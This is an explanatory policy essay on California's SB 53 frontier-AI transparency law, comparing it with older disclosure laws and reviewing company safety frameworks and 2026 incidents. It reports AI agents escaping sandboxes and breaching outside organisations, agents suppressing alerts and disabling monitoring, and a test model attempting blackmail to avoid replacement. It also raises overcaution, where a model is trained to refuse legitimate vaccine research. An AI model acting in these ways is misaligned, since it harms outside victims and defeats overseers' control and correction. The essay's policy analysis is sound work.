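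If a company will answer only a few questions, they want it to say which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it plans to respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards it applies to the internal models, and what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks partly answer the first and third questions. For example, OpenAI lists access controls and logging, and xAI describes steps it "may" take in an emergency, up to temporarily shutting a system down. Neither company gives the proportion of training changes that a person reviews, though xAI says it may publish a related figure, the share of its code that its models write.

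Companies have disclosed more about internal use voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statements that it set aside 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview for misaligned behaviour before using the model widely in-house, and that its staff became about four times as productive with it. They also report that David Rein of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later in 2026, METR published the first risk assessment to compare internal use across companies, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. The assessment compared the companies' practices rather than their SB 53 paperwork, and SB 53 did not require them to take part.

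The act may have made this easier, since a company that must assess its internal use every quarter has less extra work to do when an evaluator asks about it. This is a guess, and the same four companies had other strong reasons to reassure governments in 2026.

Charnock and colleagues concede that reports on internal use are hard to verify without access to the models. But they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can compare later facts with a company's published framework. This deterrent depends on those facts becoming public, as several did in 2026.

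### How the 2026 incidents came to light

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing carried out an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and the research organisation Redwood published reports on the incident. METR counted about 1,200 agents in the test, roughly 700 of which joined the attack.

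The victim therefore told the public before OpenAI knew it was involved. SB 53 puts no duty on victims. At most, it required OpenAI to send the state a confidential report within 15 days of discovering the incident, which would have meant by early August.

Even this duty may not have applied. Nobody has reported a death or injury from the attack, so the state would probably have to rely on the category for models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls. That category excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exclusion applies because the agents were taking a hacking test. The state could reply that the test was designed to measure hacking, not whether agents would get around OpenAI's controls. If OpenAI did file a report, the public can't see it.

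Readers of OpenAI's published framework would have had no warning of the attack. Six weeks earlier, the company wrote in it that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that it ran models in isolated environments with limited connections to the outside. It didn't give the exceptions to that default or explain how it checked that the isolation worked. Even if the sentence was true, it gave readers almost no help in estimating the chance of an escape.

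On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three real organisations during faulty evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The public learned of the earliest case at least three months after it happened. Anthropic may have discovered the breach long after the event, so the delay does not show that it hid anything. But the disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's, when every developer had a strong reason to look through its old tests. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case.

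OpenAI reported the next incident faster. On 20 September an agent in one of its training runs reached an outside chatbot without permission, and OpenAI had reported this by 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). At about the same time, it disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). The public learned of those events weeks or months after they happened.

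In each of these cases, the public learned what had happened from statements by the victim or the developer that SB 53 does not require. The act might have alerted the state to some of them earlier, and officials may know of others. The first official summary of incidents isn't due until 2027, and because it will be anonymised, readers may not be able to tell whether it includes the attack on Hugging Face.

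## Does publicity change what companies do?

A disclosure law can change what a company does even if the public learns nothing new. A developer that expects customers, journalists and officials to read its safety report may fix an embarrassing weakness before publishing, and nobody outside will learn it existed. If publicity works this way, SB 53 could make models safer even though the first documents published under it contained few surprises.

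Bommasani and colleagues expected competition to produce a "race to the top" in safety practices. Once companies publish their safety measures and outsiders verify them, a company that does less than its rivals stands out and attracts scrutiny. This prediction assumed verification, which SB 53 does not require, so the act might have a weaker effect even if the theory is right.

The theory is much older than AI. The Stanford Law School essay on the "disclosure gambit" traces it through securities regulation, environmental law and consumer protection, and credits it with letting governments act where they could not have passed stricter rules. Researchers have studied those older laws for decades, and the findings are mixed.

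### From a published report to a changed decision

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, describe the chain of events that a disclosure law needs to work. The law makes a company publish information, and readers notice it and work out what it means for them. Some of them act on it, perhaps by buying elsewhere or complaining to a regulator. The company notices their reaction, works out the cause and responds. Even then, the law succeeds only if these responses serve its purpose. A shopper who reads a nutrition label and picks biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat has responded to the label but done nothing to reduce heart disease, which was Congress's aim.

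When publicity fails to change what companies do, it is usually because people have little time and rely on habit, so they don't use the information. Readers use new information if it helps them get something they already want, they can understand it, and it reaches them when they are choosing. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets all three conditions, but a patient in an ambulance rarely sees a hospital's death rate in a state database.

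A safety report puts pressure on a company only if customers read it, understand it and are willing and able to leave, so the pressure shrinks quickly with each step. Suppose a developer earns $4 billion a year in profit from business customers and is considering a safeguard that costs $20 million a year. Customers who account for 10% of that profit read its safety report, half of them understand it, and 5% of those who understand it would leave over a bad one. The developer would lose 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 × $4 billion, or $10 million a year, so it saves money by leaving the safeguard out. With twice as many readers, it would break even. If customers have no better supplier, it loses nothing however many of them read the report.

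Fung and colleagues reviewed the research on eight American disclosure laws and judged how well each had worked.

| What the law makes public | Verdict | Who used the information |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' finances | Highly effective | Investors and analysts |
| Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles | Highly effective | Diners |
| Banks' mortgage lending by race, income and area | Highly effective | Advocacy groups and bank regulators |
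| Nutrition facts | Moderately effective | Mainly educated, health-conscious shoppers |
| Factories' toxic releases | Moderately effective | Legislators and regulators, much more than residents |
| Hazardous chemicals at work | Moderately effective | Employers and chemical companies, more than workers |
| Hospitals' and surgeons' results | Ineffective | Few patients |
| Coming factory closures | Ineffective | Workers with little time to find another job |

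The verdicts rest on other people's studies, some of them early, and the verdict on restaurants has not held up well. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) extended the analysis to eighteen policies and concluded that such laws are frequently "ineffective or counterproductive".

### Toxic releases

In 1986, two years after a chemical leak killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India, Congress ordered American manufacturers to report how many pounds of each listed toxic chemical their factories released. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first figures in 1989 in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory.

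James Hamilton's event study *Pollution as News* (1995) compared companies' share prices on the day the US Toxics Release Inventory figures came out with the prices that movements in the wider market would predict. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. Journalists were also more likely to write about the companies with the largest toxic releases. *On the Obligation to Provide Environmental Information in the 21st century* (Massier and Römer, 2012) found similar losses in Germany, where environmental rules were already strict.

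For a company worth $1 billion, a loss of $4.1 million is about 0.4%. The loss may also have little to do with reputation, since investors who see a high figure for toxic releases might sell because they expect the company to pay for a clean-up, a fine or a lawsuit. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) reports that reactions differed between industries, which would make sense if the expected costs differed too.

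Releases reported to the Toxics Release Inventory fell by about 43% over its first eleven years, according to the EPA, and supporters of disclosure laws have cited the fall ever since. Nobody had recorded toxic releases before the inventory, so researchers can't tell whether they were already falling. Congress also tightened the rules on toxic air pollution in 1990, so any effect of publicity is mixed up with the effect of ordinary regulation.

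The fall itself is in doubt. Fung and colleagues cite research showing that some companies lowered their figures by changing how they estimated releases, and others switched to chemicals that were not necessarily less toxic. The inventory counted pounds released, and journalists treated the totals as a measure of danger when they named the "worst polluters". A factory could move down that list by cutting 10,000 pounds of a mild solvent while adding 100 pounds of a carcinogen.

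Research is divided on whether residents near the factories responded to the figures. Fung and colleagues found no sign that the figures had affected house prices or produced the expected local campaigns. Sanders, an economist at the College of William and Mary, later studied an expansion of the data and found that it had led households to revise their beliefs about the pollution around them. People may therefore respond when the news is specific enough.

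Federal regulators had wanted stricter controls on toxic chemicals for more than a decade but lacked reliable data, and the inventory's first figures helped them get stricter laws. This supports the argument that disclosure produces evidence for later rules more than it supports the reputational argument. But some manufacturers promised drastic cuts nearly a year before their figures came out, probably because they feared publicity.

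### Restaurant kitchens and operating theatres

Los Angeles County adopted restaurant grades in 1997. An inspector scores each kitchen on a 100-point checklist, taking off points for rodent droppings or food served twice, and the restaurant must post its A, B or C in the window. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C. Inspection scores improved, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

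In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader repeated the comparison with more data and found that the fall in illness could not be attributed to the grades. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades appeared, so admissions would have dropped afterwards anyway. They dropped by a similar amount in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Ho later became a senior adviser to California's working group on frontier AI.

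Their study measured illness, so diners may still have rewarded restaurants that looked cleaner. But if the restaurants responded by earning inspection points for things that had little to do with food poisoning, the law changed their behaviour without achieving its purpose. It is therefore uncertain whether the best-known success of disclosure reduced illness.

Surgeons' report cards did more obvious harm. In the 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill each surgeon's patients were, but no formula captures everything a surgeon can see. The formula might give a patient a 4% chance of dying in surgery when her surgeon, having examined her, thinks it is closer to 12%. The operation might still be her best option, but performing it would, on average, worsen the surgeon's published record.

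A 2003 paper by David Dranove and three co-authors compared elderly heart patients in the two states with similar patients elsewhere, before and after report cards were published. It found that surgeons in the two states shifted towards healthier patients. Very ill patients more often went to better hospitals, which helped them, but on balance they did worse and their care cost more. The finding depends on patients in other states being a fair comparison, though it agrees with an earlier study, cited by Fung and colleagues, that suggested report cards discouraged surgeons from taking severely ill patients.

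Surgeons changed their behaviour even though surveys found that few patients knew the report cards existed and most relied on family and friends. One study found that hospitals with high death rates did not lose patients, although another found that good results brought some hospitals and surgeons more business. Fear of being judged can evidently change people's behaviour before any customer reacts, and it pushes them towards whatever improves the published number.

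A frontier developer could respond in the same way. xAI, for example, could lower the rate at which its models answer restricted biology and chemistry queries by training them to refuse anything similar, including questions from people who develop vaccines.

### Customers who can go elsewhere

Readers of SB 53 documents lack several advantages that diners and investors have. Someone other than the restaurant or company decides what to measure and how to present it. Diners and investors get a grade or number they can compare with others, and if they dislike it they can easily eat next door or buy a different share. The American Prospect's review of *Full Disclosure* listed agreed measures of performance among the conditions for success, along with readers willing and able to make better choices. Frontier AI has no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, and its customers would not bear much of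 the harm.

Mortgage disclosure is a more promising precedent, because the people it was meant to help had often been turned away by banks and could not punish a bank by leaving it. Advocacy groups used the lending figures to put pressure on individual banks. Regulators considered the figures when a bank asked permission to merge, and researchers found that banks tended to improve their lending before they applied. The publicity worked partly because banks needed approval from regulators who read the figures. California has no comparable leverage over frontier developers, since SB 53 does not require them to ask the state's permission for anything.

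### Grading the AI companies

Since 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has tried to supply the simple score that SB 53 lacks. It says it wants to create "reputational pressure". For the July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven academics and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June.

| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Answered the institute's 2026 survey |
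|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | No |

Of the eight companies graded both times, one received a higher grade and four received lower ones. These results don't fit a race to the top, although the institute added indicators on military use and safety incidents, which may have lowered some grades. Five companies answered the survey for this edition, the same number that Fortune (2025) reported for the previous one.

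Meta is the most plausible case of a company responding to the rankings, since it improved after publishing a more detailed safety framework. But the institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Legal requirements are at least as likely as the rankings to explain Meta's improvement.

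Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to dangerous limits, and some made the pledge depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported these changes prominently. Companies that can see one another's promises can also see when a rival relaxes one, and may take that as permission to do the same.

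The grades have their own weaknesses. Los Angeles restaurant inspectors go into the kitchen, but the institute's reviewers rely on published documents and the companies' survey answers, so a company could earn a better grade by writing better documents. The 37 indicators include answering the survey and endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company might reject that statement for reasons unrelated to its own safety practices. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned its readers, many of whom buy software for businesses, that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs.

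Mistral, a French developer of models that anyone can download and modify, came last. It told the news agency AFP that the institute's framework didn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The same article reversed the positions of two other companies, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, which shows that even letter grades can be misreported to the public.

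A bigger problem is that no company scored well. Diners can pass up a restaurant with a C for one with an A, but businesses have no A-rated frontier model to buy. The best grade for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of highly capable systems, was a D+.

Companies have sometimes changed course after public criticism. In May 2024 press reports revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company released former employees from the promise. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, and published one in August after researchers at rival companies complained. These changes were easy for the companies to make, and xAI's report came when the model was already on sale.

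Criticism changed companies' behavior less where more money was at stake. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models, despite public objections.

### The cost of candour

Publicity could also lead companies to disclose less. In May 2025 Anthropic published a report on Claude Opus 4 that described a test set in a fictional company. The model, acting as an office assistant, could read emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers had deliberately left it few options besides accepting its replacement or threatening to expose the engineer. It attempted blackmail in 84% of the runs in which the emails implied that the new model shared its values.

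News outlets reported in headlines that Anthropic's new model resorted to blackmail when engineers tried to take it offline. Anyone who read only the headlines could have thought this had happened to a real engineer.

A month later Anthropic published results from a similar test of 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The headlines in May had been only about Anthropic's model because no other developer had published such a result.

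It is hard to show that the coverage harmed Anthropic. The company went on publishing unflattering results, and a year later the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it a B+ for sharing information, the highest mark any company received in any category. Experts seem to have rewarded the same candour that brought the company bad press. Whether a company keeps publishing such results may depend on whether its executives care more about expert opinion or press coverage.

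A good reputation can also attract criticism. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, used Anthropic's top grade to strengthen a story about a reported link between its technology and an attack on a school in Minab, Iran. Dario Amodei had said he did not know how the military had used the system. Anthropic would not have avoided the story by saying less about its safety tests, because the story was about its conduct.

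Secretive companies also get bad press, as xAI did over Grok 4 and Mistral did for ranking last. But candid companies run the particular risk of publishing a vivid result that no competitor has published. A law could remove that risk by making every developer run and report the same test. SB 53 doesn't require this, so the easiest way for a developer to avoid headlines about its model attempting blackmail is still not to test for it.

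### Who could put pressure on a developer

Business customers are the most likely readers of a safety report. The safety sheets that employers had to keep by law on hazardous chemicals suggest how business customers might use one. Workers could understand only about 60% of the sheets, which had little effect on their habits. But 30% of employers in one survey had switched to safer chemicals, and the sheets became a useful way for chemical companies to inform their corporate customers. A bank's engineers could use an AI developer's report similarly, though they would look mostly for dangers to the bank, such as leaked data or false answers. No large buyer is publicly known to have changed developers because of a catastrophic-risk assessment.

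In the clearest case of customer pressure, a powerful buyer penalised a company for keeping a limit on the use of its model. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic gave up the contract because of its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

Insurers have a better reason than customers to worry about harm to strangers, because they might have to pay for it. Bommasani and colleagues mentioned incentives for insurance as a way to make the market give more weight to public safety. An insurer could demand evidence of good safeguards and charge companies more if they didn't provide it. But in late 2025 several large American insurers sought regulators' permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies, which would remove their reason to inspect those risks.

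Staff have shown that they can make a company reverse a decision. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Many of those employees owned shares whose value depended on the company's growth. Employees have also campaigned for safety, and in 2024 current and former staff of several AI companies signed a letter asking for "a right to warn" the public. Employees know more than any published report contains, so a published framework is more useful to them as a promise they can hold their managers to than as a source of information. Companies can make this harder, and the institute's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic.

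The evidence on how investors react to disclosure comes mostly from pollution, and it may not carry over to AI. Toxic releases don't help a factory sell its products, but a dangerous capability can help a company sell an AI model. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which might worry regulators but please shareholders. Investors might react badly to news of weak safeguards because they would expect lawsuits or delays. But a report that disclosed both a dangerous capability and weak safeguards could raise or lower the share price.

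Courts can impose costs a company can't ignore. Families have brought wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. After the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in August 2025, the company announced parental controls for ChatGPT. These cases did not depend on SB 53, and they involve identifiable victims and records of the conversations. A family whose relative died in an attack with a biological weapon might never learn whether the attacker had used a model, or which one. Injured people can't sue under SB 53 itself, but they could use a developer's published promises as evidence in an ordinary negligence case.

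## Do companies promise less when the law holds them to their promises?

SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a strict promise carries a legal risk that a loose one doesn't. This gives companies a reason to word new documents vaguely, and could also lead them to withdraw promises they made before the law existed. Several developers weakened their safety policies between 2024 and 2026, but they had other reasons to do so, and some of the changes came before Newsom signed the act.

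### What a broken promise costs

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 18 hours of sales, for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and about 26 minutes of sales for a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has promised not to release a model until a particular safeguard passes a test. The safeguard is late, and releasing on time anyway would bring in an extra $50 million. If the Attorney General has a 20% chance of discovering the breach and winning in court, the expected penalty is $200,000, so the company does far better by breaking its promise. Vaguer wording that cut that chance to 2% would reduce the expected penalty by only $180,000.

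Now suppose the maximum penalty were $1 billion. Breaking the strict promise would carry an expected penalty of $200 million, so the company would delay the release. With the vague wording, the expected penalty would be $20 million, so the company could release the model and come out $30 million ahead. A higher penalty gives companies more reason to keep strict promises but also more reason to avoid making them. Both effects are weak at the maximum penalty SB 53 sets.

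Lawyers would still prefer to avoid a case, because the state might allege several violations, and a lawsuit takes staff time and could expose internal documents. But a developer that regrets a promise can easily escape it by revising its framework.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best-known promise to disappear after SB 53 took effect was Anthropic's pledge to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. The original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, quoted by PC Gamer, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. Anthropic also described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53, and does not contain that commitment.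 It recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The changes were compared in detail by Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable | Anthropic will delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can show they have contained the risk |
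| Theft of model weights by states | Anthropic would need protection at a future capability level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Models that do AI research | First threshold: a model that could replace an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then have to argue that it had made the risk acceptable | One threshold: a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The argument is a recommendation for the whole industry |
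| Current protections against chemical and biological weapons | In force | Kept |

Williams and Freund point out that even the 2023 version of the pledge let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, dated October 2024, widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic was therefore already giving itself more room almost a year before Newsom signed SB 53.

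Fear of SB 53 is a poor explanation for the February change. Two months earlier, Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the act and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. California can penalise Anthropic for departing from the framework but apparently not for departing from the policy. Legal risk might still have played a small part, because the act also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, and a company that no longer intended to pause would be at less legal risk if it stopped promising to.

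Anthropic itself cited competition. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Firstpost quotes the company as blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The new text supports this explanation, although companies have an obvious interest in blaming their rivals. The text's conditions for delaying a model all concern what competitors have built or how safe those competitors are, and a lawyer worried about SB 53 would have had no reason to write them that way.

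Anthropic's experience with its old policy probably contributed to the rewrite as well. Under that policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one of its justifications for the rewrite. The same problem affects any promise that takes effect only when the company itself judges that a condition has been met, whether or not a law enforces it.

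Anthropic still recommends the strict safeguards for everyone, so a lower estimate of the danger can't explain why it dropped the pledge. A lower estimate may explain why the new policy drops radiological and nuclear weapons and no longer refers to cyber operations. Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic now thinks these are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The compliance framework Anthropic wrote for the law still covers all of them, so on these risks it is broader than the company's own policy.

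The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, were at first mostly negative too, but came to think that admitting the limits of a promise was better than leaving in place one the company would not honour.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

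OpenAI loosened its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, on 15 April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the new version no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The new version also let OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* attributed this provision to growing competitive pressure.

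OpenAI presented the update as an improvement that would add detail about how it designs safeguards and checks that they work. An online review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, partly agreed, and praised the new version's better structure and its attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But the review concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI didn't state in the sections on safeguards how confident it had to be that they worked.

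In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the EU's rules. It describes this document as meeting "the baseline legal requirements" and keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has separate documents for legal compliance and its own policy.

The enforceable document is stricter than the voluntary one in a few places. It restores manipulation as a risk category, probably because the EU's code requires it. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release works better than testing before it. The document has no exception for when rivals are careless. In it, OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk until further safeguards make that risk acceptable.

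The word "acceptable" leaves OpenAI a lot of room, though. Under the Preparedness Framework, a "High" rating triggers safeguards associated with that rating. The governance framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards, without tying particular ones to its tiers of dangerous ability. This is what we would expect if companies promise less where the law can hold them to it, because the state can't directly enforce the Preparedness Framework, which links danger and response more firmly. A less suspicious explanation is that OpenAI was summarising its practices for two legal systems at once and left the details in the older document.

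The separation may not hold up in court. The governance framework says that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions. The Attorney General could argue that this makes part of the voluntary policy binding. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

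### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came in February 2026 and concerned the meaning of one promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, a rating for models that can, roughly, automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but applied the rating as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

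The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards in case the model deceived its developers or sabotaged safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have done so. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that autonomy and was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

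OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report that accompanied the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original text was unambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the text was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had led the benchmarks for long autonomous tasks.

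OpenAI applied different standards of caution in its two judgements. It assumed the model had the hacking ability because it could not rule that out. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy, but concluded from substitute tests and expert opinion that the model lacked that ability. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because OpenAI had also used hacking tests to rule out the High rating for earlier models. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the autonomy tests were good enough to rule out the ability.

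OpenAI could probably have avoided the argument by publishing an amended framework with a justification. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the act requires so little of companies. Companies choose their own plan and can change it.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome is publicly known. After the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misbehaving models, this time for models it used in-house on a large scale. The governance framework in place by then does not contain the disputed requirement.

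Employees may be better placed than watchdogs to prove such a breach. The law firm Steptoe notes that whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue a developer themselves, and that once they make an initial showing, the developer has to disprove their claim. But such a suit concerns the retaliation, not the broken promise.

### The Attorney General's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) identifies the legal grounds as public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers the community, and California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair or fraudulent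 business practices.

SB 53 seems to play little or no part in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) and AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) both describe the 31-page complaint without mentioning the act or OpenAI's framework under it, though the complaint itself may refer to them. In the state's biggest case against a frontier developer, the claims that Bonta's office chose to publicise rest on older and broader laws.

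The older laws have practical advantages for Bonta. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from the risky ones, which could cost the company far more than $1 million. Under SB 53, he would have had to show that OpenAI broke a specific duty. It is hard to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" mitigations, and OpenAI could have argued that the attack fell outside the act's definition of a reportable incident.

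In the suit, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive, including claims that it ran its experiments under strict controls and constant oversight. If the court accepts this theory, a company will get much less protection from moving an ambitious promise from an SB 53 document to a voluntary one, because a deceptive blog post could also break the law.

The suit may also make companies warier of admitting problems. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a later research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. If OpenAI had published neither, Bonta would have had less to quote. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, saying it answered subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts"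 and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites CyberScoop.

OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published on the attack and said it had strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

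The court might reject Bonta's theory. Even if it accepts the theory, companies can't stay silent, because SB 53 requires them to address ten topics, however vaguely. A large developer that wants to limit its exposure can shorten its blog posts and soften its wording, but it can't abandon its framework.

### Promises that grew stricter

Several commitments became stricter or more specific after the law took effect. Anthropic's new policy promises a public discussion within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. Any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets that standard. Anthropic may also justify going ahead by arguing that its models add relatively little to the risk other developers' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term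 Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and costs about the same to adopt.

Anthropic's policy has unusually detailed rules for outside reviewers. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must have no close personal relationships with anyone there. They see a nearly complete version of the report and may publish criticism, including of the company's conduct. But Anthropic must commission a review only if a report both covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one and omits information an outside researcher would need. Williams and Freund objected that Anthropic otherwise sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

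Most of these are promises to explain, whereas most of those Anthropic dropped were promises to stop or to spend heavily on security. Competition accounts for this better than fear of penalties. An extra report does little to weaken a developer's position against its rivals, but a pause could weaken it a lot. A company worried mainly about lawsuits would have cut back on reports too, since each one contains statements the state could later call false.

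Other developers also promised more. After January 2026, OpenAI added tiers for loss of control and Google strengthened its promise to protect against insiders. xAI stated its limit on answering restricted biology and chemistry queries as a number in the enforceable document, though a vaguer phrase would have been legally safer. The EU's rules may again partly explain these changes.

In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI even asked California to make SB 53 stricter, though it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who suspected that tougher rules would also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. That may well be right, but a company worried mainly about legal exposure would hardly have asked for more of it. Companies that are reluctant to bind themselves alone seem more willing to accept rules that also bind their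 rivals. Anthropic takes a similar view in its new policy, which proposes that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough.

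## Standards and independent audits: what they would add, and why California now proposes them

SB 53 leaves a developer free to make vague promises, choose easy tests and leave out bad results. An outside standard would take the choice of wording and tests away from the developer, and an independent audit would make it much harder to hide a result. Governor Newsom released proposals for both on 18 November 2026, less than 14 months after he signed SB 53.

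### One claim, checked three ways

If a developer claims in a transparency report that its model gives no serious help with biological weapons, the value of that claim depends on who chose the test behind it and who saw the results.

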